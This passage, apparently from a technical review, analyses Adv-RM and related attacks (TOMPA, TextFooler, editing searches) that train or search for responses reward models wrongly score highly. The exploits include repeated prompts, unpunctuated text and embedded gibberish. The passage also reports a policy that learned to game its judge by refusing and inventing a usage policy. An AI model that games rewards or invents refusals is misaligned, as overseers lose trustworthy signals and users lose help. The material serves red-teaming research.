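where η is a step size. If the responses fall short of the threshold on average, μ rises and the policy gains more from raising R1's score. If they exceed it, μ falls. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this alternation between updating the policy and updating the multiplier as standard practice in constrained RLHF.

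*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the method to train helpful language models while limiting the harm measured by a separate cost model. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of that harm, so it tracks a moving average. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied multipliers to reward hacking. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards, and found the point beyond which raising each score made the output worse. They then used multipliers to bring each score to that point and keep it there.

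#### What a multiplier offers

With a multiplier, researchers don't have to guess how heavily to weight the constraint. For this reason, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for multipliers over fixed weights. In one experiment, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 brought it within that range. The step size affects how quickly the multiplier reaches a suitable value, whereas a fixed weight determines where training ends up.

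Ramirez and colleagues' criticism does not apply directly to Adv-RM, because it concerns weights that act on the constrained quantity at all times. They exempt classical penalty methods, which act only when the constraint is violated. Adv-RM's penalty is closer to these, since a response that passes the threshold receives no penalty. T(x) also remains in the reward as an explicit standard that anyone can check.

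The table shows why a constant weight on R1 would be a poor substitute for the two branches. If μ never changes, C earns the most when μ is below about 12.3 and E earns the most when μ is above it, so no value of μ makes A the best response. Ramirez and colleagues explain that a weighted sum can reach only trade-offs on the outer, convex edge of what is possible. A lies inside that edge.

Letting μ adapt would not help as long as the constraint applied to the average score. μ would rise while the policy wrote C and fall while it wrote E. Training might swing between the two, or settle on a mixture of about five Cs for every E, which meets the constraint exactly. That mixture has an average weighted gap of about 46.7, so it solves the averaged problem much better than A does, but it contains no errors by the target.

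A fairer comparison would apply the multiplier to the share of responses that fail. Each failing response would then receive its weighted gap minus μ. A would score higher than C once μ passed 38.2, and the multiplier could reach that value without anyone setting it by hand. If the permitted share were zero, however, the multiplier could never fall, because the share of failures cannot go below zero. Peng and colleagues accept this in their own method, which penalises each response by the amount of its violation, with a weight that can only grow, up to a fixed cap. They note that the usual theory of multipliers is likely to fail under such strict constraints, because it requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin.

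Their results suggest that judging each response separately is worthwhile. They trained Llama 3.2-3B with their method and with *Safe RLHF*'s multiplier. The cost model used in training rated 91.5% of responses safe with their method and 76.7% with the multiplier. GPT-4, which was not used in training, rated 68.6% and 45.9% safe, respectively. Adv-RM's task differs from theirs in many ways, but it also has to stop some responses from offsetting others.

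#### What a multiplier costs

Multipliers add little computation. Ramirez and colleagues found that they increased running time by about 5% in one task and by under 2% in another. Instability is a bigger problem. The multiplier responds to violations that have already happened, so it can keep rising after the policy has begun to comply and then stay high for too long. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy and the multiplier can oscillate.

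Moskovitz and colleagues found that noise in training made the multipliers unstable, so they used a function to keep the multipliers within fixed bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that this function made the multipliers react too slowly in a later implementation, so that implementation clipped them at the bounds instead. Moskovitz and colleagues also note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies seen during training, and the final policy may not be close to that average.

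One of their variants maximised the two scores while limiting how far they could rise. It did worse than their other constrained methods, and they attributed this to instability, which they say is common when the objective conflicts with the constraint. Adv-RM has this kind of conflict because R1 and R2 learned from similar data, so a change that lowers R2's score will usually lower R1's too.

Several groups have tried to reduce the oscillation with techniques from control engineering, which adjust the multiplier according to both the size of the violation and how it is changing (e.g. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, 2026). According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), oscillation is a known problem even with a single multiplier, and it gets worse when a neural network must supply a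 different multiplier for each state. Adv-RM's threshold varies by prompt, so a version that enforced it separately on each prompt would similarly need a different multiplier for each one.

Some work on language models has gone back to fixed penalties. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier with a constant penalty that applies only when average harmfulness exceeds its limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess below any chosen amount, with the required penalty inversely proportional to that amount. In practice they use a moderate value. They decided against constraining each response because the constraint would have to hold for the worst response the model could write, which they expected to make training brittle. Adv-RM has a weaker requirement, since it penalises only the failing responses that the policy writes and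 offers no guarantee about the rest.

#### Which suits the search better?

A fixed penalty is probably the better choice for Adv-RM, mainly because violations do little harm. Researchers use the adversarial policy only to collect responses, and they can discard those that fail the threshold. In a chatbot or robot meant to be safe, every violation that remains after training is a failure. The adversarial policy also passes about half the time at the start, so it doesn't need a penalty that rises gradually to lead it to acceptable responses. A fixed penalty also keeps the reward for a given response the same throughout training, so an increase in average reward means the policy has got better at the task.

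The hard threshold has its own drawbacks. If R2 scores a response −2, moving R1's score from just below T(x) to just above it raises the reward from about −25 to about 20. T(x) is estimated from a sample of the starting policy's responses, so sampling error can put a response on the wrong side of that jump. Researchers also have to reconsider the penalty whenever they change λ, since a value that is large enough for λ = 8 may be too small for λ = 12. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy can satisfy the constraint. A fixed penalty doesn't provide this warning, so researchers have to track the share of passing responses to notice the problem.

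Bukharin and colleagues did not test Adv-RM with a multiplier, so the case for the fixed penalty relies on the formulas and on experience with other tasks.

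## How is the adversarial policy trained, and which parts of the method matter?

The adversarial policy starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. At each training step, a program draws a batch of prompts from an ordinary RLHF dataset, and the policy writes four responses to each. R1 and R2 score every response, and the two-branch formula turns each pair of scores into a reward. The RLOO algorithm then uses the rewards to update the policy's weights. The program also saves the responses.

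In the experiments with a gold model, R1 and R2 differ only in the order of their training data. For attacks on released models, Bukharin and colleagues used a different strong reward model as R2. R2 was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward when the target was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B or Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. When the target was the 70B model itself, R2 was an unreleased in-house model.

### One update with RLOO

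RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, moves the policy's weights in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes response y more probable. The number in front sets the size of the change, and its sign determines whether y becomes more or less probable. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, a typical reward to compare it with. The method uses the reward's value but not its gradient, so the sudden jump at T(x) causes no problem and researchers don't need access to the reward models' weights.

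RLOO takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. With k responses,

advantage of response i = R_i − (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

Suppose the policy answers one prompt with responses A, B, C and E from the earlier table. A is the response the search is meant to find. Both models give B and E high scores and C a low score.

| Response | Reward | Average of the other three | Advantage |
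|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.8 | −17.2 | 38.0 |
| B | −10.5 | −6.7 | −3.8 |
| C | −26 | −1.6 | −24.4 |
| E | −15 | −5.2 | −9.8 |

The update makes A much more probable and the other three less probable. The advantages always sum to zero, so a response gains only by scoring above its group's average. If the policy had written a response worth −20 in place of A, B's advantage would have been +9.8. The policy can therefore make progress before it has found any error, by learning to prefer the ordinary answers that pass the threshold but get the lowest scores from R2.

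*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) explains that leaving a response's own reward out of the baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. With four responses, including it would shrink every advantage by a quarter.

Ahmadian and colleagues recommend RLOO over proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF. In their experiments, a plain REINFORCE-style method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward from an unfinished response, and it typically needs up to four models in memory. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also cites the memory saving as a reason to use RLOO. The saving is especially useful for Adv-RM, which has to run a second reward model.

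Ahmadian and colleagues argue that such a simple method works because the starting model is strong. The model concentrates its probability on a few plausible next words, which keeps the updates from becoming too noisy. This argument is weaker for Adv-RM, because training deliberately pushes the policy away from plausible text and the reward jumps sharply at the threshold.

### Settings and the training curve

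Bukharin and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 64. They don't say whether a batch was 64 prompts or 64 responses, so each step used either 256 or 64 responses. They also don't report which of their three values of λ (8, 10 and 12) worked best or how much the choice mattered.

The one published training curve for the adversarial policy comes from the experiments with a gold model. The R1 score rises, the R2 score falls, and the gold reward ends up low. The rise in R1 is a little surprising because the policy's reward depends mainly on R2. It probably happens because the policy learns to pass the threshold more often, which should raise the average R1 score.

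The fall in R2 is the more informative part of the curve because it shows that shuffling the training data differently was enough to give one model errors that the other did not share.

### Was there a KL penalty?

Bukharin and colleagues probably trained the adversarial policy without a KL penalty, though they don't say so explicitly. Their reward has no KL term, and their list of settings includes no KL coefficient. But they ran their experiments in NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's training toolkit, and related NVIDIA work routinely used the penalty. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which shares four authors with the Adv-RM paper, trained ordinary chatbots with a leave-one-out baseline, four responses per prompt and a KL penalty. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the toolkit's REINFORCE program with a KL coefficient of 0.01.

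A leftover penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 would hardly have mattered. Suppose training made each word of a 200-word response 1.65 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. The whole response would then be e^100 times as probable, and the penalty would be 0.01 × 100, or one point. At λ = 10, the policy could offset this by lowering R2's score by a tenth of a standard deviation.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should have a penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues call it crucial in ordinary RLHF because a policy trained without it becomes less coherent. But incoherent text with a high score is the kind of error that a search for errors should find. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) omits the penalty when training a policy to write nonsense that reward models score highly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation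 of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" to exploit a reward model while evading a classifier that tries to detect exploitation. It keeps the penalty to rule out degenerate text that trivially gets a high reward.

Whether to use a penalty depends on which errors one wants to find. A chatbot in training starts from a model much like the attacker's and usually stays fairly close to it, so it will reach the nearby errors first. A penalty keeps the search among those errors. Without one, the search also finds errors that ordinary training might reach only after a very long run, or never.

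Bukharin and colleagues promised to release all their code and data. The code would settle what Adv-RM did, but no public repository seems to have appeared. They posted the paper on 8 April 2025, revised it three days later, and had not revised it again by July. Bukharin's dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment* (2025), is dated two weeks after the revision and covers the attack in its last chapter.

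### The filter

The saved responses come from the whole training run, including the early steps when the policy still wrote ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues keep a response only if it meets two conditions:

R1(x, y) > T(x) and Z(R1(x, y) − λR2(x, y)) > 1.96

Z is the z-score of the weighted gap relative to the gaps for the starting policy's responses, so it is high only when the gap is unusually large compared with those.

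For normalised scores, the gap has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + λ² − 2λρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores. With λ = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation is about 9.1, so a response needs a gap of about 17.9. Response A passes with 20.8. Response C has a gap of 59 but fails because its R1 score is too low. A response that only just meets the R1 requirement needs an R2 score below about −1.8, or about −2 if the two models were completely uncorrelated, which puts it in roughly the lowest 2% to 4% of ordinary responses.

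Few ordinary responses would meet both conditions. If the scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, about one response in a million would. At a correlation of 0.7, about 700 in a million would. Real scores may have fatter tails, but the calculation suggests why Bukharin and colleagues train a policy instead of sampling from the starting model and keeping the responses on which R1 and R2 conflict. With sampling, they would have to discard an enormous number of responses to collect the thousand or so that they use for retraining.

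### What happens when a part is removed

Bukharin and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the method to see how much each contributes. They used a gold model and counted strict successes, which are responses that the target scores above average and the gold model scores far below average.

| Version | Strict success | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.91% | 2.27 |
| Without filtering | 73.27% | 3.94 |
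| Without unequal weights | 16.41% | 3.13 |
| Without the threshold | 0% | 0 |

They say only that every component helps. They do not explain the drops or say whether each row removes only one component or also those removed in the rows above. The reward formula suggests an explanation for each drop that works under either reading.

**Filtering.** Without the filter, the share of attacks that fail rises from about 7% to about 27%. The policy samples its words at random, so even after training it sometimes writes an ordinary answer or one that R1 scores too low. The filter discards most of these. Nearly three quarters of the attacks still succeed without it, so most of the success comes from training the policy rather than from filtering.

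With unequal weights (λ = 1), responses A, B, C and E earn 2.8, 0.3, −26 and 3.0, and their advantages are 10.4, 7.0, −28.0 and 10.6. The update now reinforces E, an excellent answer, slightly more than A, and it makes B more probable too. The policy mostly learns to stay above the threshold, which good answers already do.

The size of the penalty may explain part of this drop. A penalty of 25 is comparable to the weighted gaps when λ is 10, but much larger than them when λ is 1. Bukharin and colleagues don't say whether they reduced the penalty for this run. If they did not, the 16.41% understates what is achievable with equal weights.

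Without the threshold, C's reward is its full weighted gap of 59. In the same group of four, C's advantage becomes 60.6 and A's falls to 9.6. Text that both models score low is also far easier to write than text that only one of them wrongly scores high, so the policy will produce responses like C much more often. The outcome is similar with equal weights, because C's gap of 5.0 is still the largest of the four. A policy that writes like C cannot succeed, because success requires an above-average score from the target.

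The standard errors are about the size expected from testing on 128 prompts, so they don't appear to include variation between training runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary from run to run, and a single unlucky run could exaggerate a drop. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 93% to 16% or to zero, and the formulas predict both. The 20-point effect of the filter is less certain. Bukharin and colleagues report no such ablation for the released reward models, where R1 and R2 differ much more and the best weights may be different.

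### Why the policy repeats itself

Bukharin and colleagues describe their adversarial responses as "not very diverse". One would expect this kind of training to produce repetition. Suppose a response without punctuation earns a high reward on one prompt. The update changes weights that the policy uses for every prompt, so the policy starts leaving out punctuation on other prompts too. Before long, all four responses to a prompt lack punctuation and earn, say, 20.8, 21.2, 20.4 and 20.4. Their advantages are then all within a point of zero, so further updates change the policy little. Another trick might earn 30, but the policy can learn it only by writing a response that uses it, which becomes less likely as the first trick becomes more common.

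The reward also does not favour variety, so without a KL penalty the best possible policy gives the same highest-scoring response to a prompt every time.

Zhang and colleagues used a different algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. This magnifies small differences, so the policy still gets a strong signal when its responses earn similar rewards. The policy's outputs were still full of repeated fragments, perhaps because a stronger signal only helps it refine the trick it already has.

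Saving responses from the whole run helps somewhat because it preserves tricks that the policy later stopped using. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, tried to prevent the problem more directly. They trained a generator to turn correct steps in mathematical solutions into wrong ones that a reward model would accept. Along with a KL penalty, they gave the generator an entropy bonus, which rewards it for spreading its probabilities over many options. They also trained the reward model on errors from both current and past versions of the generator, so that it would still detect old tricks. Beigi and colleagues similarly train their classifier on stored past attacks that it still fails to recognise. Replaying old attacks does not make the attacker's new ones more varied, however.

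### Why not edit existing responses?

Older attacks on language classifiers alter an existing text. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and StyleAdv rewrites the text in another style, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose. Bukharin and colleagues tried both on reward models. For TextFooler, they generated up to 100 altered versions of each response and selected those that raised the target reward model's score the most.

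These attacks are designed to change a classifier's output without changing the text's meaning. An attack on a reward model has nearly the opposite aim, which is to make a response much worse while its score stays high. Swapping in a synonym may raise the score, but the answer remains about as good as it was, so the gold model seldom disagrees with the target about it. A policy that writes the whole response can drop all the punctuation or insert a passage of nonsense, which synonym swaps would not produce.

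Editing also has to start over for each response, whereas a trained policy can attack a new prompt by answering it. The drawback is the repetitiveness described above. A trick has to work on many different prompts to succeed across a whole dataset, so the policy tends to find systematic weaknesses and miss errors specific to one question.

Zhang and colleagues argue that Adv-RM's attacker is confined to readable language. Its reward doesn't require this, and the attacker did find that one reward model tolerates gibberish in the middle of a long answer. The constraint comes from reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a policy already writes occasionally, and a fluent chat model very rarely writes pure nonsense. Zhang and colleagues got around this by replacing each token (a word or piece of a word) with another, using a fixed mapping, before the policy's text reached the reward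 model. In one version of the attack, the target reward model's average score for the scrambled text rose from −18 before training to +44 afterwards, compared with 17 for answers written by GPT-5.

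## How often does the search succeed, and who decides?

An attack succeeds if the target prefers a response that the gold judgement ranks lower. Let y₁ be the adversarial response, y₂ an ordinary response to the same prompt, and G the gold reward. Bukharin and colleagues count a success if

R1(x, y₁) > R1(x, y₂) and G(x, y₁) < G(x, y₂)

Two responses of similar quality can pass this standard test by chance. Suppose R1's scores and the gold scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If the target prefers one of two ordinary responses, the gold model will prefer the other about 14% of the time. The experiments with a gold model therefore also use a strict test:

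Z(R1(x, y₁)) > 0 and Z(G(x, y₁)) < −1.96

The target model must score the response above the starting policy's average, and the gold model must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Bukharin and colleagues describe the second condition as the bottom 5% of the starting policy's scores, but on a bell curve only 2.5% of scores fall that low, so the test is harder to pass than they say. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one ordinary response in a million would meet both conditions.

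### Results with a gold model

In the synthetic experiment, R1 and R2 differed only in random seed. The attacker generated four responses to each of 128 prompts, and the team kept the one with the largest weighted gap.

| Attack | Training prompts, standard | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, standard | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |
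| TextFooler | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-optimisation | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| Answer to another prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adv-RM did better on the test prompts than on the training prompts, which is unusual, and Bukharin and colleagues don't explain why. The attacker had therefore not just memorised tricks for particular prompts. A perfect score on 128 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of about 98%.

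Keeping the best of four attempts raises the success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine this effect in jailbreaking, where attackers try to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

One published comparison gave a new method 392 attempts per prompt and its rival only one. With 392 attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues tried repeating harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak. They counted a request as successful if any of 50 attempts worked, and got a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

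Adv-RM gains less from its four attempts because the team chose among them by weighted gap, without using the gold model. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the benefit. If choosing by weighted gap always found a successful attempt when there was one, a strict rate of 92.91% would require a success rate of only 48% per attempt. If it did no better than chance, the rate per attempt would be 92.91%. The 73% in the ablation without filtering falls between these limits, and may be the rate for a single attempt if "filtering" there included choosing among the four.

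The success rate after selection is the one that matters for collecting retraining examples, because the failures can be discarded. But it overstates how often the attacker's raw output exposes an error.

The choice of gold model also helps Adv-RM. R2 was trained on the gold model's preferences, and the attacker was trained to write responses that R2 scores low, so a high success rate partly reflects how well R2 imitates the gold model. If the gold model unreasonably penalized some harmless feature and R2 had learned to do the same, good responses with that feature could count as successful attacks. The gold model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, was also one of the three released models that Bukharin and colleagues attacked, so they had direct evidence that its scores are not always reliable.

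### Why the other attacks did worse

TextFooler's success rates of 10% and 19% on the standard test are close to chance, since synonym swaps rarely change quality much. None of TextFooler's attacks passed the strict test, and StyleAdv's rewrites failed even the standard test.

For the over-optimisation baseline, Bukharin and colleagues trained an ordinary RLHF policy against R1 for 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results. They found that it often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Much of what raises R1's score also makes a response better, and this policy, unlike Adv-RM's, had no incentive to avoid real improvements.

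The comparison with TextFooler is weak evidence about editing attacks in general, because TextFooler had a small search budget. The Adv-RM paper reports 50 edited versions per prompt in its main text and 100 in its appendix, while Adv-RM's attacker was trained for about 12 hours on 16 GPUs. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin gave editing attacks far more attempts in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026). They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs one good response with three worse ones, and edited the worse ones until a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored them above the good one. At each step, the search tried up to 256 edited versions and kept the best 16, for at most 512 steps.

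Replacing words with plausible alternatives from a language model succeeded in 99.3% of cases, after an average of about 49 steps, or roughly 12,000 edited versions per attack. Simple typing errors and duplicated, deleted or swapped words succeeded in 93.3%. Tamber and colleagues warn that reward models can look more robust than they are when the search is limited to a small number of attempts.

Their attacks also had an easier task, because they began with a response that was already worse than its competitor and only had to raise its score. Bukharin and colleagues paired each edited response with its own original, so TextFooler had to both make the response worse and raise its score. Neither result shows how TextFooler would compare with Adv-RM on the same task with equal computing time.

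### Results on released reward models

For the released models, R2 was a different strong reward model, and Bukharin and colleagues replaced the gold model with three judges: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and a group of four people.

| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | TextFooler | 19.61% | 56% | 2% |
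| | Over-optimisation | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Adv-RM | 83.01% | 71% | 24% |
| | TextFooler | 13.2% | 27% | 1% |
| | Over-optimisation | 23.64% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Adv-RM | 78.85% | 76% | 82% |
| | TextFooler | 17.86% | 38% | 2% |
| | Over-optimisation | 17.65% | 23% | 19% |

The four annotators judged 50 samples per method without knowing which attack had produced them. For each pair of responses, they could say that one was better or that the two were of similar quality. All four received every pair, but Bukharin and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed or how their answers were combined.

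The language models judged pairs for 128 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. A preference counted only if it was the same both times, which protects against position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three smaller models on 1,120 pairs of answers and found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the Adv-RM experiments, an inconsistent verdict counts as a failed attack, so an unreliable judge lowers the success rate.

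Adv-RM beat both baselines on every target, regardless of the judge. The smallest lead was 21 points, on the 70B model with Llama 405B as judge. This is good evidence that the search finds errors that ordinary over-optimisation rarely reaches.

The exact rates are less certain. The paper's introduction gives success rates of "over 80%" on the three models, but no single judge put all three above 80%. Human judges put Nemotron-4 at 78.85%, with a standard error of 5.76 points, so their results don't show whether it is more or less vulnerable than the 70B model. With only 50 samples, even the 100% for Skywork is compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

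These experiments also use only the standard test, under which a response slightly worse than an ordinary one counts the same as complete nonsense. So their rates can't be compared with the strict rates from the synthetic experiment.

### Why people and Llama 405B disagreed

People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70B model successful, while Llama 405B judged only 24% successful. The difference is about nine times its standard error, so it isn't due to the small sample. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too, which could explain the difference.

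A formula from Chouldechova and colleagues helps to show how large the judge's errors must have been. If α is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = s · α + f · (1 − α)

Here s is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. If the people were right, α is 0.83 and Llama 405B recognised at most 29% of the successful attacks on the 70B model, since 0.29 × 0.83 is about 0.24. On Skywork, where people judged every attack successful, it recognised 99%.

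A judge this uneven is a poor basis for comparing reward models. With Llama 405B as the judge, attacks succeed more than three times as often on Nemotron-4 as on the 70B model, while people found the two about equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues show that such comparisons can mislead even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same on both systems. In their example, two systems are both vulnerable to 50% of attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each.

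Llama 405B may share some of the 70B model's errors, since both are Meta's Llama models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family. A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A response that exploits a weakness in one Llama model may exploit the same weakness in another. This explanation fits the success rates, since Llama 405B gave a low rate only for the Llama-based target.

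But three targets are too few to establish the cause, and the attacks on them also differed. Nonsense in the middle of a long answer, which worked on the 70B model, is easier to overlook than an answer that only repeats the prompt, which worked on Skywork. Position bias could also have contributed, but Bukharin and colleagues don't say how many of the remaining 76% of verdicts favoured the adversarial response and how many changed with the order of the responses.

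#### Can a judge also make the rate too high?

DeepSeek-R1 judged 56% of TextFooler's attacks on Skywork successful, while people judged 20% successful and Llama 405B judged 2% successful. DeepSeek-R1 also gave TextFooler a higher success rate than people did on the other two targets. It may have penalised clumsy synonyms that people thought made no real difference. Language-model judges can therefore overestimate or underestimate success, depending on the attack.

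Other work confirms that strong judges accept very bad responses. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers that were only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrongly accepted the words "Thought process:" alone at rates as high as 60% to 90%.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a more elaborate trick. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained a smaller judge to imitate its reasoning and scores, and then trained a Llama-3.1-8B policy against the smaller judge. The policy learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add an assessment saying the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge gave these responses high scores. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy also beat Gemini-2.0-flash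 in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. Adv-RM would have counted such responses as failed attacks if its attacker had produced them and gpt-oss-120b had judged them.

#### Would more judges help?

Adding language-model judges helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To estimate how much independent evidence n judges provide, they use

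n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For these three judges, the result is 1.41. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

The errors of frontier judges were almost uncorrelated with those of small open-weight judges (correlation 0.07), but the small judges were right only about two thirds of the time. A majority vote of the three frontier judges was correct on 93.3% of pairs, and a mixed group of eleven judges was correct on 91.5%.

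Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. Bukharin and colleagues already had human verdicts on about 50 samples per method. If the language models judged the same pairs, comparing their verdicts with the human ones would show which attacks each judge missed, but the paper reports only the totals. For now, the human verdicts give the best estimate of Adv-RM's success on these three models, despite the small samples.

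### Do the rates apply to current reward models?

All three targets date from 2024, and newer reward models do better on benchmarks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter successor scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 75.8 for the Skywork model that Adv-RM attacked and 76.7 for the 70B Nemotron. But a higher benchmark score doesn't imply a lower attack success rate, because benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary responses. Zhang and colleagues attacked this successor with gibberish and report success rates of 97.6% and 100%, though they counted any response that scored above GPT-5's answer as a success and used no gold judge.

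Some developers have also changed the type of reward model they use. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same approach. The *Nemotron 3 Nano* report cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and reduce the risk of reward hacking. Adv-RM would need some adapting to attack them, since it relies on a separate score for each response. The attacker could, for example, earn its reward when its response beats an ordinary one in a direct comparison.

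Reasoning alone probably won't prevent such attacks. The smaller judge in the experiment with invented usage policies also reasoned before scoring, and the policy still learned to exploit it. But neither that result nor the 2024 results give a success rate for Adv-RM on a generative reward model. Attacks trained on one of the 2024 targets hardly worked on the others, so measuring the rate for a current model would require training a new attacker against it and having people judge the responses.

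## What weaknesses have trained attackers found in reward models?

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of the three released models it attacked. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that simply repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward sometimes gave them to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave them to answers without punctuation.

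The three tricks are not equally bad. A response that repeats the prompt contains no answer, while an unpunctuated answer may be correct and only unpleasant to read. This may partly explain why people judged every attack on Skywork successful but only about four in five attacks on the other models. Bukharin and colleagues give examples of each trick but don't say what share of the successful attacks used it, so the attackers may also have found other tricks.

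### Do the attacks work on other models?

Bukharin and colleagues also tried each attacker's responses on the other targets. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other, although NVIDIA trained both.

The method makes transfer unlikely, so the results don't show that reward models share few errors. The 70B Nemotron served as R2 for the attacks on the other two models, so those attackers were rewarded mainly for writing responses that the 70B model scored low. Such responses could hardly fool the 70B model, which rules out two of the six possible transfers.

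The other four are fairer tests, and the 70B model's attacks failed on the 340B model, which is evidence that their weaknesses differ. But in these tests too, the attacker had learned to avoid responses that its own R2, an in-house model, scored highly. If reward models tend to share some mistakes, an attacker that avoids R2's errors also avoids some of the other models' errors.

Adv-RM therefore searches for errors that the target model makes and the second model does not. Its results provide little evidence about how many errors the models share. But they show that one model's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's, so developers would need to attack each reward model separately.

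### A search with no second model

Zhang and colleagues' method, TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack), turns everything the attacker writes into gibberish before the target scores it. A high score is then almost certainly wrong, so the method doesn't need R2 to confirm the error.

One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes eight ordinary responses to a prompt.
2. A program replaces every token in them with another, using a table that never changes.
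3. The target reward model scores the resulting text as an answer to the original prompt.
4. The training algorithm makes the attacker's original tokens more or less probable, depending on the score of the scrambled text.

Over many rounds, the attacker learns which token sequences turn into gibberish that the target likes.

Zhang and colleagues tried two tables. The first relies on model families numbering their tokens differently. Qwen3-8B writes a response, and the program looks up the response's token IDs in Llama's vocabulary, where they stand for unrelated words and fragments. The second randomly permutes a single vocabulary, so the attacker and the target can share a tokeniser.

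A permutation is reversible, so an attacker could in principle learn to write sensible English through it, like someone typing on a keyboard with the keys rearranged. But it would have to relearn the language from scores alone, which is very unlikely in a short training run, and the published examples are gibberish.

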